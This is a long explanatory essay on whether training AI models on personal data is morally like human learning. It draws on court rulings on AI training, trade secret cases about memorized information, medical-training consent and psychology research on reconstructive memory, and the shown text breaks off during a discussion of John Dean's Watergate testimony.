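# Whether training AI on personal data differs morally from humans learning from experience

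## The argument from human learning

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous quantities of text that people wrote for other reasons. Much of that text, including news reports, biographies, family blogs and arguments on message boards, is about particular people, and the companies seldom ask their permission. Defenders of the practice often reply to critics that humans also learn most of what they know about other people by watching, listening and reading, and nobody thinks they must ask permission each time. The *argument from human learning* holds that training on data about people is permissible because it is relevantly like a person's learning, which is permissible without consent.

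In a hypothetical case, a woman with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, writes about her illness under her own name on a public support forum. She describes the facial rash she mistook for sunburn, the two years it took to find a doctor who knew it wasn't, and the strain on her marriage. A nurse reads the post and becomes better at her work, asking patients with rashes about their joints as well and giving more time to people other clinics have sent home. Some months later, a company copies the forum, along with millions of other pages, and trains a model on it. Hardly anyone would say the nurse needed the woman's permission to learn from the post, but people disagree about whether the company needed it to train the model.

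The post is *personal data*, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable without being named. If the woman had signed with her initials but mentioned her village, her job and her diagnosis, a neighbour could still have worked out who she was. The post is still personal data even though she put it on an open forum, although that may affect what others can do with it.

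### How training works

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that it better predicts a body of examples. A large model has billions of weights.

Developers first have to collect the examples. Meta, the owner of Facebook, took about two-thirds of the data for its first two Llama models from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gathers the text of websites and gives it away, according to the facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Such a collection can include a public support forum. Engineers then copy this data several times. In the same court's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup counted four kinds of copy that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, made of each book it selected: a working copy, a cleaned copy without page numbers and running heads,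 a copy with short runs of characters (tokens) converted to numbers, and a compressed copy inside the finished model. Alsup assumed the existence of the fourth for the sake of the ruling. Engineers use the term verbatim memorization when a model's weights encode a training sequence so that the model can reproduce it word for word or nearly so.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains that a new model's weights are random numbers and its output is useless. The model improves by predicting each token from the text before it. The token that actually came next serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The philosopher Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026) calls it one of the more startling discoveries in the field that such a simple task produces systems able to translate, summarise and converse.

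The woman's post includes the line "I thought the rash was sunburn." Given the first five words, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The usual measure of its error is the *loss*, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. If it gave "sunburn" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.1 it would be about 2.3. Gradient descent then moves each weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*, so that *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. One sentence barely changes the weights, but over billions or trillions of predictions "sunburn" becomes slightly more likely to follow "rash" in any conversation with any user.

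Finally, the company puts the model into a product, usually with other software around it. Anthropic, for instance, filtered both what users typed and what the model returned. The model does not look up its training text when it answers. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, a set of notes on how people talk about generative AI, points out that the model has only what its weights hold.

Collecting the text, training on it and producing outputs are separate acts, and a company can do wrong in any one of them without doing wrong in the others. It might break into a private archive and never train on what it took. It might collect openly and train, and then sell a chatbot that tells an employer about the woman's illness. Alsup treated the three acts separately. He held that training on the books was lawful but that keeping a permanent library of more than seven million pirated copies was not. He did not rule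 on outputs, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their work. The $1.5 billion settlement that followed was mainly about the pirated library, according to the legal scholar Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*.

The nurse's conduct divides in the same way: she opens a page, learns from it, and later talks to people. She would do wrong at the first step if she guessed the woman's password to read the post, and at the third if she gossiped about the woman by name. The argument from human learning concerns only the second step, so a defender who wins it must still justify how the company got the text and what its product may tell people.

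### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A person may learn from what she properly encounters about other people, without asking them.
2. Training a model on personal data that the developer properly obtained is relevantly like a person's learning.
3. So a developer may train a model on such data without asking the people it describes.

The word "properly" sets aside disputes about how the data was collected. Almost all the remaining difficulty is in "relevantly like". In *When Is Fair Use "Fair" for AI (and When Is It "Use")?*, the philosopher Boyd (2024) spells out a version of the argument about creative works. On this version, a person may read, watch and listen to a great deal, use it to make new things, and profit from them. An AI can do the same. The only difference that might matter is how much it takes in and how fast, and neither quantity nor speed matters morally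 or legally. Anyone who says that training is relevantly like learning must also hold that some set of differences doesn't matter, even if they never list them.

One way the argument may fail is that premise 1 may be too broad. A man who reads everything a former girlfriend has posted to work out when she is home alone is learning from pages that anyone may open, but few people would defend him. If people's permission to learn is narrower than premise 1 assumes, then the similarity between AI training and human learning gives developers only that narrower permission.

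Premise 2 may instead hide a morally relevant difference. A *disanalogy* is any respect in which two things differ, and a nurse and a data centre differ in many. A *morally relevant difference* is a disanalogy that changes what is permissible when everything else is held fixed. We can therefore test for one by changing a single feature, keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes. We can either give the nurse a feature of the model or give the model a feature of the nurse.

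Many objections to comparing AI training with human learning start from the difference in mechanism. If neuroscientists discovered that the nurse's brain adjusts its connections by something very close to gradient descent, nobody would conclude that she now needed the woman's consent, and she would not need it if they discovered that her brain works quite differently. Mechanism alone therefore seems to make no moral difference. The objection that brains do not work like that is incomplete until someone explains what follows from the difference. It might affect what the system retains, for example, or who can extract it.

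Our judgements in this test get less reliable as the imagined nurse gets stranger. The test can also miss features that matter only in combination. A nurse who remembers every word but reads only ten posts in her life seems harmless, and so does one who reads a million posts but retains only general impressions. A nurse who reads a million posts and remembers every word in effect holds a register of patients.

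### "Learn" and "memorize"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its verbs. Boyd objects that "listening", "studying" and "learning" describe the acts of beings with moral status, so applying them to a program hides a gap in the reasoning. Smit makes a similar complaint about Alsup's ruling, whose reasoning he reconstructs as a syllogism: learning is free, training is learning, so training is free. He thinks the second step is a metaphor that the judge took literally, and that the conclusion therefore fails.

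That refutes the claim that training *is* learning. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the two are relevantly alike, which could be true even if "learning" were a metaphor. Smit partly concedes this in a footnote. He allows that Alsup may have thought them similar enough for the law to treat alike, but objects that Alsup should then have explained why.

The word "learning" can be used without metaphor. Rothschild offers a general definition on which learning is any computational process that uses input data to improve performance. Training qualifies, but, as Rothschild points out, so does a word processor that changes the font when the user picks a new one. Nobody would infer from the nurse's permissions what a word processor may do. In this thin sense, premise 2 is true but doesn't show that training is permissible. In the rich sense, learning is what the nurse does when she reads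 about a stranger's bad years and comes away more patient. Permission comes naturally for that kind of learning, but a defender of the argument then has to show that training is like it. The argument looks strongest when a speaker shifts from one sense to the other.

There is a serious scientific case that AI and human learning are alike in some ways. Rothschild argues that if AI proves a useful model of human learning, it will show that people also learn largely by small corrections of error. He cites evidence that dopamine signals in mammals track the gap between expected and actual reward, much as some training methods do. He also notes that models need vastly more data than any person encounters, use algorithms with no known biological counterpart, and fail in ways that people do not. These findings concern how brains work and, by the test above, do not yet bear on whether the company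 should have asked permission.

Engineers who say that a model "learns" mostly don't mean to compare it to a person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, describe "learn" and "memorize" as terms of art whose definitions "bear little resemblance to human mechanisms". They note that an actor memorizes a script on purpose, and that people distinguish this from merely remembering something. A model has no such distinction, and the examples it memorizes got no special treatment in training. "Learn" makes training sound innocent, while "memorize" can suggest that somebody's words were deliberately stolen. The word "data" is not neutral either. Copyright Office staff use it as shorthand but note that creative works are not merely data in the ordinary sense. The same is true of a person's account of a marriage under strain.

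### Who uses the comparison and who rejects it

Both an AI company and a US president have compared AI training to human learning. Boyd reports that Udio, whose software generates music, likened its model to students who listen to music and study scores. Smit quotes President Trump telling an audience in July 2025 that "if you read an article and learn from it," the law must let AI use that knowledge without thousands of contract negotiations.

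*Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the argument. Perault wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups. He argues that people may read, analyse and build on whatever they can lawfully access, and that this principle should also cover machine learning. His best evidence is search engines, which copied the open web without bargaining with each publisher and could not have worked otherwise. Website owners who objected could post a file called robots.txt asking automated visitors to stay away. Many search companies have honoured these requests, although the law does not generally require it.

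Perault accepts some limits on this freedom; he would not let a developer get round a paywall, for example. While arguing that platforms should not decide for the users whose posts they host, he also says that individual users should have controls over how their data is used. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to human learning. The woman on the forum has no control over whether the nurse learns from her post, and nobody proposes to give her any. If she ought to have some control over the company's use of it, even just a signal that developers may choose to respect, then training differs from learning in some way that matters, and Perault does not say what the difference is.

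In the Anthropic case, the authors who sued were the first to compare training to human learning. They argued that using books to train Claude was like using them to teach a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid it. In his order of 23 June 2025, Judge Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," he wrote, and making people pay each time they recalled a book would be "unthinkable". When the authors said that models would flood the market with competing books, he answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Smit observes that the complaint extends to schoolchildren only for someone who already accepts that training is learning. Alsup also had other grounds for his ruling, chiefly that training used the books for a very different purpose and that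 no infringing copy reached the public. He added that infringing outputs would make it a different case.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, called the schoolchildren comparison an "inapt analogy". He reasoned that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He also said that a model, unlike a human reader, extracts statistical patterns by predicting words billions or trillions of times, and that a teacher who gives a student a book equips one person, whereas Meta was building a tool for everybody.

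Chhabria used both differences in Meta's favour when he discussed the purpose of the copying, rejecting law professors' argument that training is like reading and so serves the same purpose as the books. He thought the tool's reach could multiply human expression. When he discussed the market for the books, he treated the same reach as a danger, and he expected that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had offered no evidence of such harm to their own sales. The same difference thus helped the company on one question and hurt it on another, so finding a difference between training and human learning did not by itself show which side it favoured.

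In May 2025, the Copyright Office rejected both premises of the comparison. *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, a polemic by the Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for rights holders, quotes the relevant passages. Against premise 2, the Office wrote that people keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and histories, while training involves making perfect copies and analysing them almost instantly. Against premise 1, it pointed out that the law does not excuse everything a person does in order to learn; a student may not copy every book in the library to get an education. The objection to premise 1 is harder for defenders of training to answer, because it would apply even if a model learned exactly as the student does.

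An appeals court has since ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used legal summaries owned by Thomson Reuters to train a rival search tool for court opinions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the Third Circuit that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company had copied protected material for a highly similar purpose and meant to compete directly. ROSS's tool did not generate new text, and Alsup had distinguished the lower court's ruling against ROSS on that ground.

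### Authors' works and other people's lives

All of these rulings concern authors, and the woman on the forum is not complaining as an author. In Chhabria's account, the main purpose of copyright law is to preserve the incentive to create. The injury that matters most is lost sales, and she has no sales to lose. Copyright also protects only a writer's wording, leaving anyone free to restate the underlying facts. If a chatbot told her employer about her lupus in entirely new words, it would not infringe copyright, though this may be exactly what she feared. If it instead recited a short story she had written about invented people, she might have a copyright claim but no privacy complaint.

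For one of the books in the Anthropic case, the two interests belong to different people. Charles Graeber's *The Good Nurse* is a true account of murder in hospitals. Graeber held the copyright and could sue. The patients and colleagues the book describes had no part in the case, and no ruling on fair use could have settled whether anyone had wronged them. The remedies differ too. Chhabria noted that a company that loses on fair use will often have to pay for a licence. For a novelist, that may be nearly as good as having been asked, but a fee would not make the woman's employer forget what it had learned.

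The differences between reading and training identified in the copyright disputes can also be tested on the woman's case, but judges decided how much each one mattered by looking at a market she was never in. Copyright law also can't settle how broad premise 1 should be when the subject is a person's life, because it barely covers what the nurse may do with the woman's story. Other rules do cover this, and some already bind the nurse. She may read the post and learn from it, but the rules of her profession forbid her to repeat to a neighbour what a patient has told her on the ward.

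## The limits on what people may learn and use about others

Premise 1 of the argument from human learning applies equally to a nurse who does her job better because of a patient's secret and to one who repeats the secret to a neighbour. "Learn" covers several acts, and people are far freer to do some of them than others.

### Acquiring, retaining, using and disclosing

A person can acquire information about someone else by reading, hearing or seeing it. She may then retain it and let it affect what she does, which is using it, and she may also disclose it to others. None of these steps guarantees the next. A nurse can overhear a diagnosis and forget it by evening, or remember it for forty years and never act on it.

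Ordinary morality limits how people acquire information. A nurse who opens the chart of a neighbour on another ward does wrong by looking, even if the chart is dull and she never mentions it to anyone. The same is true of reading a flatmate's diary, listening at a door, or befriending a man to find out about his sister. Snooping is wrong even when it reveals only what the victim would willingly have told the snoop.

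Morality also limits what people may disclose, even when they learned it innocently. A man who confides to a friend that he is leaving his wife wants the friend to know, but not their colleagues. Using information can be wrong even when nobody discloses it. A landlord who overhears that a tenant is pregnant and invents a pretext for not renewing her lease wrongs her without telling anyone. Someone who knows about a politician's affair may be free to tell a newspaper or to keep quiet, yet he may not offer to keep quiet for money. Philosophers disagree about why such blackmail is wrong, but almost nobody thinks it is more acceptable if he learned of the affair honestly.

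People rarely blame each other for remembering. Someone who swears to keep a secret promises not to tell it, and nobody expects her to forget it. A judge who instructs jurors to disregard something a witness blurted out is asking them to leave it out of their reasoning, since they can't forget it on demand. But a man who keeps returning in his mind to what he saw through a bathroom window may be doing the woman a further wrong, although most people would say the main wrong was looking. Papers and files are treated differently. A former lover can reasonably ask for letters or photographs back, and data protection law covers files but not what people merely remember.

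This freedom to remember might exist because people cannot forget at will. Nobody could obey a duty to forget, and enforcing one would mean policing minds. If that is the reason, the freedom does not extend to a company that can choose what to put into a model before training begins. But the freedom might instead exist because a memory that its owner never uses or discloses seems to hurt nobody. In that case, a company could also be free to keep personal information in a model's weights, provided that nothing about the person ever came out of them.

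### Secrets carried away in the head

Trade secret law deals with remembered information more fully than any other body of rules. A trade secret is information, such as a recipe or customer list, that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Employees have to know such things to do their jobs, and they still know them when they leave. Trade secret cases therefore show how judges reason about someone who learned something properly, cannot unlearn it, and wants to use it. Like the copyright rulings, they can't settle how much weight a patient's privacy deserves.

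Murphy (2023), in *Can't Get It Out of My Head*, traces the American treatment of remembered secrets back to *Peabody v. Norfolk* (1868). An employee who had contracted not to reveal a secret process for making gunny cloth left for a competing firm, which used the process. The Massachusetts court held him liable. The judges focused on his breach of confidence, attached no importance to his having taken the process in his memory, and did not ask how it had got there. The US Supreme Court took the same starting point in 1917, writing of a similar dispute that "the property may be denied but the confidence cannot be." Courts also held that an employee who deliberately memorized his employer's secrets was in no better position than one who copied them down, and in 1925 an Illinois court called the difference "immaterial".

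A New York court had seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in 1911. A man had joined a competitor of his old firm and begun soliciting the old firm's customers from memory. The court refused to stop him, reasoning that it had no power to make him "wipe clean the slate of his memory". But he could use what he knew only if doing so involved no breach of confidence, and it was still unclear whether the customers' names were secret. Some courts developed rulings like this into what Murphy calls the Memory Rule, which exempts certain kinds of remembered information. Its standing is now controversial. Courts still apply a related doctrine that leaves employees free to take their general knowledge, skill and experience to their next job.

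Innocent use of remembered information was harder to deal with. In *Booth v. Stutz Motor Car Co.* (1932), a car maker's chief engineer had studied an outside designer's plans and returned them, and the company later built a car that resembled them. A federal appeals court held the company liable even assuming the engineer had not copied the plans deliberately, because his "unconscious assimilation" of them was still a breach of trust. This rule is severe because people can't guard against borrowing they don't notice. The statutes that now govern most American cases are milder as written. A person is liable for using or disclosing a secret only if, at the time, he knew or had reason to know that he had acquired it under a duty of confidence or through some other wrong. Murphy finds that judges apply this requirement unevenly. In one case, the court inferred that an employee had the necessary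 knowledge from a broadly worded agreement he seems to have signed more than ten years before he used the information.

Murphy would have courts ask what the employee knew about the particular piece of information. An employee who memorized it in order to take it away should be liable, almost regardless of what he believed about its status. If he simply remembers it and knows that it came from his old job, he should be liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that it was confidential. He should not be liable if he has forgotten where he learned it or sincerely believes it is his own idea. The reasons for this are partly practical. People tend to forget where they learned something before they forget the thing itself, so a worker could not check the origin of every idea, and the burden would grow with each job he had held. He would also sometimes have to give a new employer a worse solution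 while knowing a better one.

Deliberate memorizing can leave evidence. Redmond and Peacock (2025) describe a federal case in California about two private bankers who left Citibank for a competitor. Citibank presented evidence that one of them had searched its client system for five particular people shortly before he resigned. The court confirmed that a former employee may be liable for client information he kept only in memory.

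The Ohio Supreme Court's *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin* (2008) concerned an employee who took no documents. Al Minor & Associates, an actuarial firm with about 500 clients, hired Robert Martin in 1998 to work on pension plans and did not ask him to sign a contract. In 2002, while still employed there, he set up a company to sell the same services. He resigned the next year and won 15 of the firm's clients, using only his memory to find them. A lower court ordered him to pay $25,973 for the lost fees. Martin argued that his former employer should not control the use of his memory, and that it could have protected itself with a contract.

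The judges ruled against him unanimously. They reasoned that Ohio's statute protects "information" without mentioning written or other physical forms, and that the legislature could have excluded memorized information. *Supreme Court of Ohio Rules That Memorized Lists May Constitute Trade Secrets* (2008), a lawyer's commentary, points out that they also adopted a moral argument from a legal treatise. A second commentary, *Ohio Supreme Court Agrees That Former Employee's Use of Secret Client Information* (2008), quotes the passage at length. According to the treatise, courts should decide such cases by looking at the relationship between the parties and how the defendant behaved. Distinguishing memorized information from written information "places a premium upon good memory and a penalty upon forgetfulness". It would be odd to excuse an employee who takes a list by memorizing it and punish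 one who has to write the same list down.

The ruling covers only trade secrets. The court accepted that every employee leaves with casual memories of the job, and it left people free to use whatever is not a trade secret. It took it as given that Martin's list was a trade secret because he argued too late that his clients' details were available on the internet. A list recalled from memory may well not be a trade secret. *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm WilmerHale, reported a ruling that partial client lists reconstructed from memory were not trade secrets.

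Both sides of the dispute about AI can use the Ohio court's reasoning. It supports the defenders' point that a difference in mechanism alone does not settle whether training differs morally from human learning. But developers cannot use it to excuse training as only a kind of remembering, because Martin relied on ordinary human memory and still had to pay for how he used it.

He had to pay for soliciting the clients, too, and would have owed nothing for knowing their names. Other courts have protected mere knowledge more explicitly. A second issue of WilmerHale's bulletin reports a ruling under North Carolina law that possessing someone's trade secrets is not enough for liability. The owner must also show that the defendant, without permission, acquired them, had a specific opportunity to acquire them, or used them. In a dispute over a former FormFactor employee, a clinical psychologist said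 the employee's new job was so similar that he "cannot do anything but use" what he knew. According to IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* (2026), the court excluded the opinion as irrelevant because testimony about someone's memory and brain function does not show that he misappropriated anything.

Two AI companies litigated the same point in June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's company, alleged that one of its former engineers had revealed training techniques during a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a law firm's page of posts, she reasoned that even if the engineer had revealed secrets, OpenAI had only received them, and a company does not legally "acquire" a secret unless it does something to get it. She also found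 that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing a secret.

### When a listener finds out

Someone who innocently receives a secret may lose the freedom to use it. *Pelican Bay Forest Products, Inc. v. Western Timber Products, Inc.* (2019), an Oregon Court of Appeals case, involved Doug Kelley, a lumber trader who was about to retire after 14 years. He gave his son-in-law, Andrew Hotmer, part of his customer list and information about the customers' preferences and payment habits. Western Timber, a competitor, hired Hotmer for that information, and Hotmer began selling to 20 of Kelley's customers. Within weeks, Pelican Bay sent letters telling Hotmer and Western Timber to stop, but they continued because Western Timber did not believe that Kelley's confidentiality agreement "would hold up".

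When Pelican Bay sued, Western Timber argued that the information could not be a trade secret because Kelley had taken it in his head. The Oregon Court of Appeals rejected this for the same reason as the Ohio judges. It accepted that Western Timber might not have known at first that Kelley was breaking a promise, in which case its early use of the list was not misappropriation. But once the letters arrived, Western Timber had notice, and a jury could find that each later use was wrongful. The court did not decide whether Western Timber was liable, only that the trial judge should not have thrown the case out.

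Ordinary morality works in much the same way. Suppose a friend tells the nurse a story about a neighbour, and she later learns that the neighbour had told it in confidence. She did nothing wrong by listening, and she can't be expected to forget it, but she should stop repeating it. Though she made the neighbour no promise herself, she has this duty because she knows her friend broke one. By the same reasoning, a developer would have a similar duty if it bought a collection of text in good faith and then discovered that someone had taken it from a clinic.

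### Agreeing in advance to forgive memory

Some businesses that share secrets agree on a more generous rule, called a *residuals clause*, which lets each side use whatever its employees retain in their unaided memory, even if they first heard it under a duty of confidence. *Residuals Clauses vs. Feedback Licenses* (2025), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives a practical reason for these clauses. When engineers from two companies work together, it may not be feasible to separate the know-how they keep from the material they were supposed to protect. An older Morgan Lewis note gives the example of a software developer that can avoid reusing a client's code but can hardly separate the general methods it learned there from its own or those it learned from other clients.

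The usual limits on these clauses closely follow the distinction between acquiring, using and disclosing information. The clauses normally exclude written and recorded material. Drafters can also exclude anything an employee memorized on purpose, and can let a company use what its staff remember but forbid it to tell third parties. They can also limit the kind of information covered. Minnesota CLE, which trains lawyers, reproduces a clause from a computing contract that covers only "general ideas, concepts, know-how and techniques". It considers a clause covering all "ideas, information and understandings" too broad for most uses.

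Murphy, who used to draft such agreements as a company lawyer, thinks they show what employers really believe about memory. Companies allow the use of remembered information in contracts under which they might be sued, but don't allow it in the contracts their own employees sign. He relies mostly on his own experience because the agreements are usually confidential. The inconsistency seems telling, but it does not prove that people have a right to use whatever they remember. Morgan Lewis advises any company disclosing something sensitive to avoid the clause entirely. A company that accepts the clause takes a risk in exchange for something, often the same freedom for its own staff, whereas the woman with lupus has made no such bargain.

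The reason for the clause also applies less well to a model. An engineer can't separate know-how from secrets before she remembers them, whereas a company can leave a document out of a training set, even if it would struggle to remove the document's influence later. Some lawyers now draft agreements with this difference in mind. Terms.Law's *AI In NDAs* (2025), one lawyer's collection of templates, lets employees use their unaided memories but denies the recipient any wider right to use an AI system trained on the same material. These templates are suggestions and don't show what most companies sign. Such terms may become more common because of a practical difficulty described in Bloomberg Law's *Non-Disclosure Agreement Drafting Must Account for AI's Risks* (2026). Confidentiality agreements often require a company to return or destroy what it received and to certify that it has done so.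 Nobody reads this as an order to erase employees' memories, but a company whose staff have pasted the material into a chatbot that trains on users' input may be unable to sign the certificate honestly.

### Learning on patients

Medical students learn from people who are ill and often frightened, so their training is closer to the woman's case than lumber sales are. They read charts, watch consultations and listen to patients' heart murmurs. The US medical privacy rule counts supervised teaching among a hospital's ordinary operations, so the hospital can let students learn from a patient's chart without separate authorisation. A doctor who learns from one patient to suspect lupus behind a rash does not need that patient's permission to suspect it in the next.

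Students have much less freedom to learn and use information about particular people. A student may read the chart of a patient she is helping to treat, but not that of a celebrity on another ward. She may describe a puzzling case to her supervisor, but not to her family in a way that lets them guess who the patient is. If she writes up the case for a medical journal and the patient could be identified, the editors will normally want the patient's written consent.

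For decades, many teaching hospitals also let students practise pelvic examinations on women under anaesthetic for surgery, often without asking them. Defenders argued that the women had chosen a teaching hospital and signed a general consent form. They also said that the examinations did no physical harm, that the women would never know about them, and that later patients would get better doctors. Some added that patients benefit from medical training and so owe something to it. Many women who found out felt violated. California banned such examinations without specific consent in 2003, and more than twenty other states have since passed laws on the practice. In April 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services told hospitals that they must obtain informed consent before students perform sensitive examinations for training, particularly on anaesthetised patients.

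A student who examines a woman without her permission may gain exactly the same skill as one who examines her with it, and later patients may benefit just as much. Neither student need remember anything about her. The first examination is still wrong, because she didn't permit it. This defeats the general claim that learning is innocent as long as the learner takes away only general skill and the other person never finds out. It doesn't show that reading without permission is wrong, because a defender of AI training can fairly reply that the injury here was to the woman's body and that reading a post involves no physical contact.

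However, hardly anyone has suggested that doctors who trained in this way should stop using what they learned. The reforms changed what later students may do. Once a skill has become general, people tend to treat it as the learner's own, even if they now condemn how she acquired it. This may be because the skill no longer contains any information about the patient, or because nobody can take it back.

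### A narrower first premise

The limits in these examples depend mostly on how accessible and how general the information is. If Martin had taken his clients' names from a public directory, he could have called them all. If he had left with only a better understanding of pension plans and more skill at calming anxious clients, the firm would have had no claim on him, although he had learned both from its clients. What the user of the information knows also matters, as it did for Western Timber once the letters arrived.

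General skill cannot always be separated from particular facts. The court protected the process for making gunny cloth, even though it was a general method, because the employer had developed it and shared it only in confidence. Patients seldom have a similar claim over general knowledge. The woman with lupus may want to keep her diagnosis from her employer, but she has no claim over the medical knowledge that lupus can cause a rash. The case is harder when a doctor has seen only one patient with a very rare disease, because almost anything she teaches about the disease is also a fact about that patient.

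Nor are particular facts always off limits. Journalists and biographers publish them about people who would rather they didn't, and are often right to. Neighbours may mention that a house has sold. The freedom to do so depends on how the speaker came to know the fact and what she is doing with it, and sometimes on whether the public needs to know. A more accurate version of premise 1 would therefore be:

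1. A person may draw general skill and understanding from what she properly encounters about other people, without asking them. She may use or disclose particular facts about them only in ways that fit how she gained access to those facts and what others may reasonably expect of her.

The second sentence is vague, as ordinary morality is on this point. The first still gives defenders of AI training substantial support. If a company obtained the forum's posts properly, and its model gained only a slightly better grasp of how people describe rashes from the woman's post, the company has done what the nurse did. If the model also holds the woman's name, her village and the state of her marriage, the permission to learn general skills does not cover those details, and the company needs some other justification. The nurse seldom faces this problem, because after a few months she will probably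 remember the lesson about joints but very little about the woman she learned it from.

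## Reconstructive memory in people

The nurse's forgetting is ordinary, because people rebuild a memory from fragments each time they recall it, filling the gaps with what they expect and what they have heard since. Psychologists call this *reconstructive memory*. Critics of AI training often appeal to it, as the Copyright Office did when it contrasted a reader's imperfect impressions with a machine's perfect copies. Whether that contrast helps the woman on the forum depends on what people forget, how quickly, and what they replace it with.

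### Losing the words, keeping the sense

People forget the exact wording of a sentence sooner than its meaning. In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played 24 taped passages to 96 people. After each passage they heard a test sentence and had to say whether it repeated a sentence from the passage exactly or changed it slightly. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, for instance by making an active sentence passive. When tested immediately after the original sentence, people noticed both kinds. After another 80 syllables, roughly half a minute of speech, they did little better than guess about changes of form but still caught changes of meaning. Someone who heard that an inventor had sent Galileo a letter might soon accept "a letter was sent to Galileo" as the original, but would still object to a version in which Galileo sent the letter.

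Readers usually forget the wording of a post, which is what copyright protects, before they finish the page, but they can still remember the facts of the woman's illness and marriage. The Copyright Office's contrast is therefore much stronger for novels than for medical diagnoses.

Meaning lasts longer in memory, but it changes. Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, gave the classic demonstration in *Remembering* (1932). He had people read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and then write it out from memory several times, after minutes, days, months and sometimes years. In the tale, a young man joins a war party, feels no pain when he is wounded, concludes that his companions are ghosts, and goes home, where he dies at sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth. The readers' versions grew shorter and more ordinary. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became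 fishing, and the ghosts often dropped out. Readers who couldn't make sense of the black thing turned it into foam at the mouth or a departing soul.

Bartlett published sample retellings but no totals, and for decades other psychologists failed to reproduce his results. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely and tested readers after fifteen minutes, a week and six months. According to Van Selst's (2013) slides for a university course, readers forgot more as time passed, and distortions made up a growing share of what they still recalled. After long delays they also added things that were not in the story.

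Information is lost faster when it passes between people than when one person recalls it repeatedly. In *Bartlett revisited*, people who recalled the same word lists several times kept about as many of the studied words each time, but the number fell markedly when each person passed the words on to the next. Familiar material holds up better. Chains of people have retold an urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker more faithfully than Bartlett's ghost story. People gossiping about the woman would probably drop the sunburn and the two years of searching within a few tellings, and keep whatever fitted their idea of a sick wife.

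### Remembering what was never there

People also remember things that did not happen. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read students lists of words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", all associated with a word missing from the list, "sleep". Students recalled the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in a second, which used more lists. On a later test, they identified the missing words as ones they had heard at about the same rate as the words actually read to them. A reader of the forum could similarly "remember" the woman complaining of exhaustion, because people with lupus often do, although she never mentioned it.

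What people hear after an event can also change how they report it. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb. The average estimate was 40.8 miles an hour when the question said the cars "smashed" into each other, 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speed had much less effect. Students' average estimate was 37.7 for a crash at 20 miles an hour and 36.1 for one of the two crashes at 40.

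The verb might only have swayed students who were unsure which speed to write down. To test this, Loftus and Palmer showed a film of a crash to 150 other students. They asked 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. There had been none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the rest. Even among students who had guessed similar speeds, those who had read "smashed" reported glass more often. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they later hear about it merge into one memory, so that people cannot tell which details came from which source. But 34 of the 50 students who read "smashed" correctly said they had seen no glass.

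If a colleague asked the nurse, "Was that the one whose husband walked out?", the nurse might come to remember that the woman's husband had left, though the woman had written only that her marriage was under strain. The nurse could form this false memory without anyone lying.

### John Dean and the tapes

The people in these experiments had little stake in what they remembered. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) examines a case with far more at stake. As counsel to President Richard Nixon, Dean had helped to hide the White House's part in the 1972 Watergate burglary. In June 1973 he gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement describing dozens of meetings. He had kept no diary, so he had gone through newspaper clippings in order and asked himself what he had been doing when each story broke. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Soon after his testimony, the committee discovered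 that Nixon had secretly recorded conversations in the Oval Office, and Neisser later compared Dean's account of two meetings with the transcripts.

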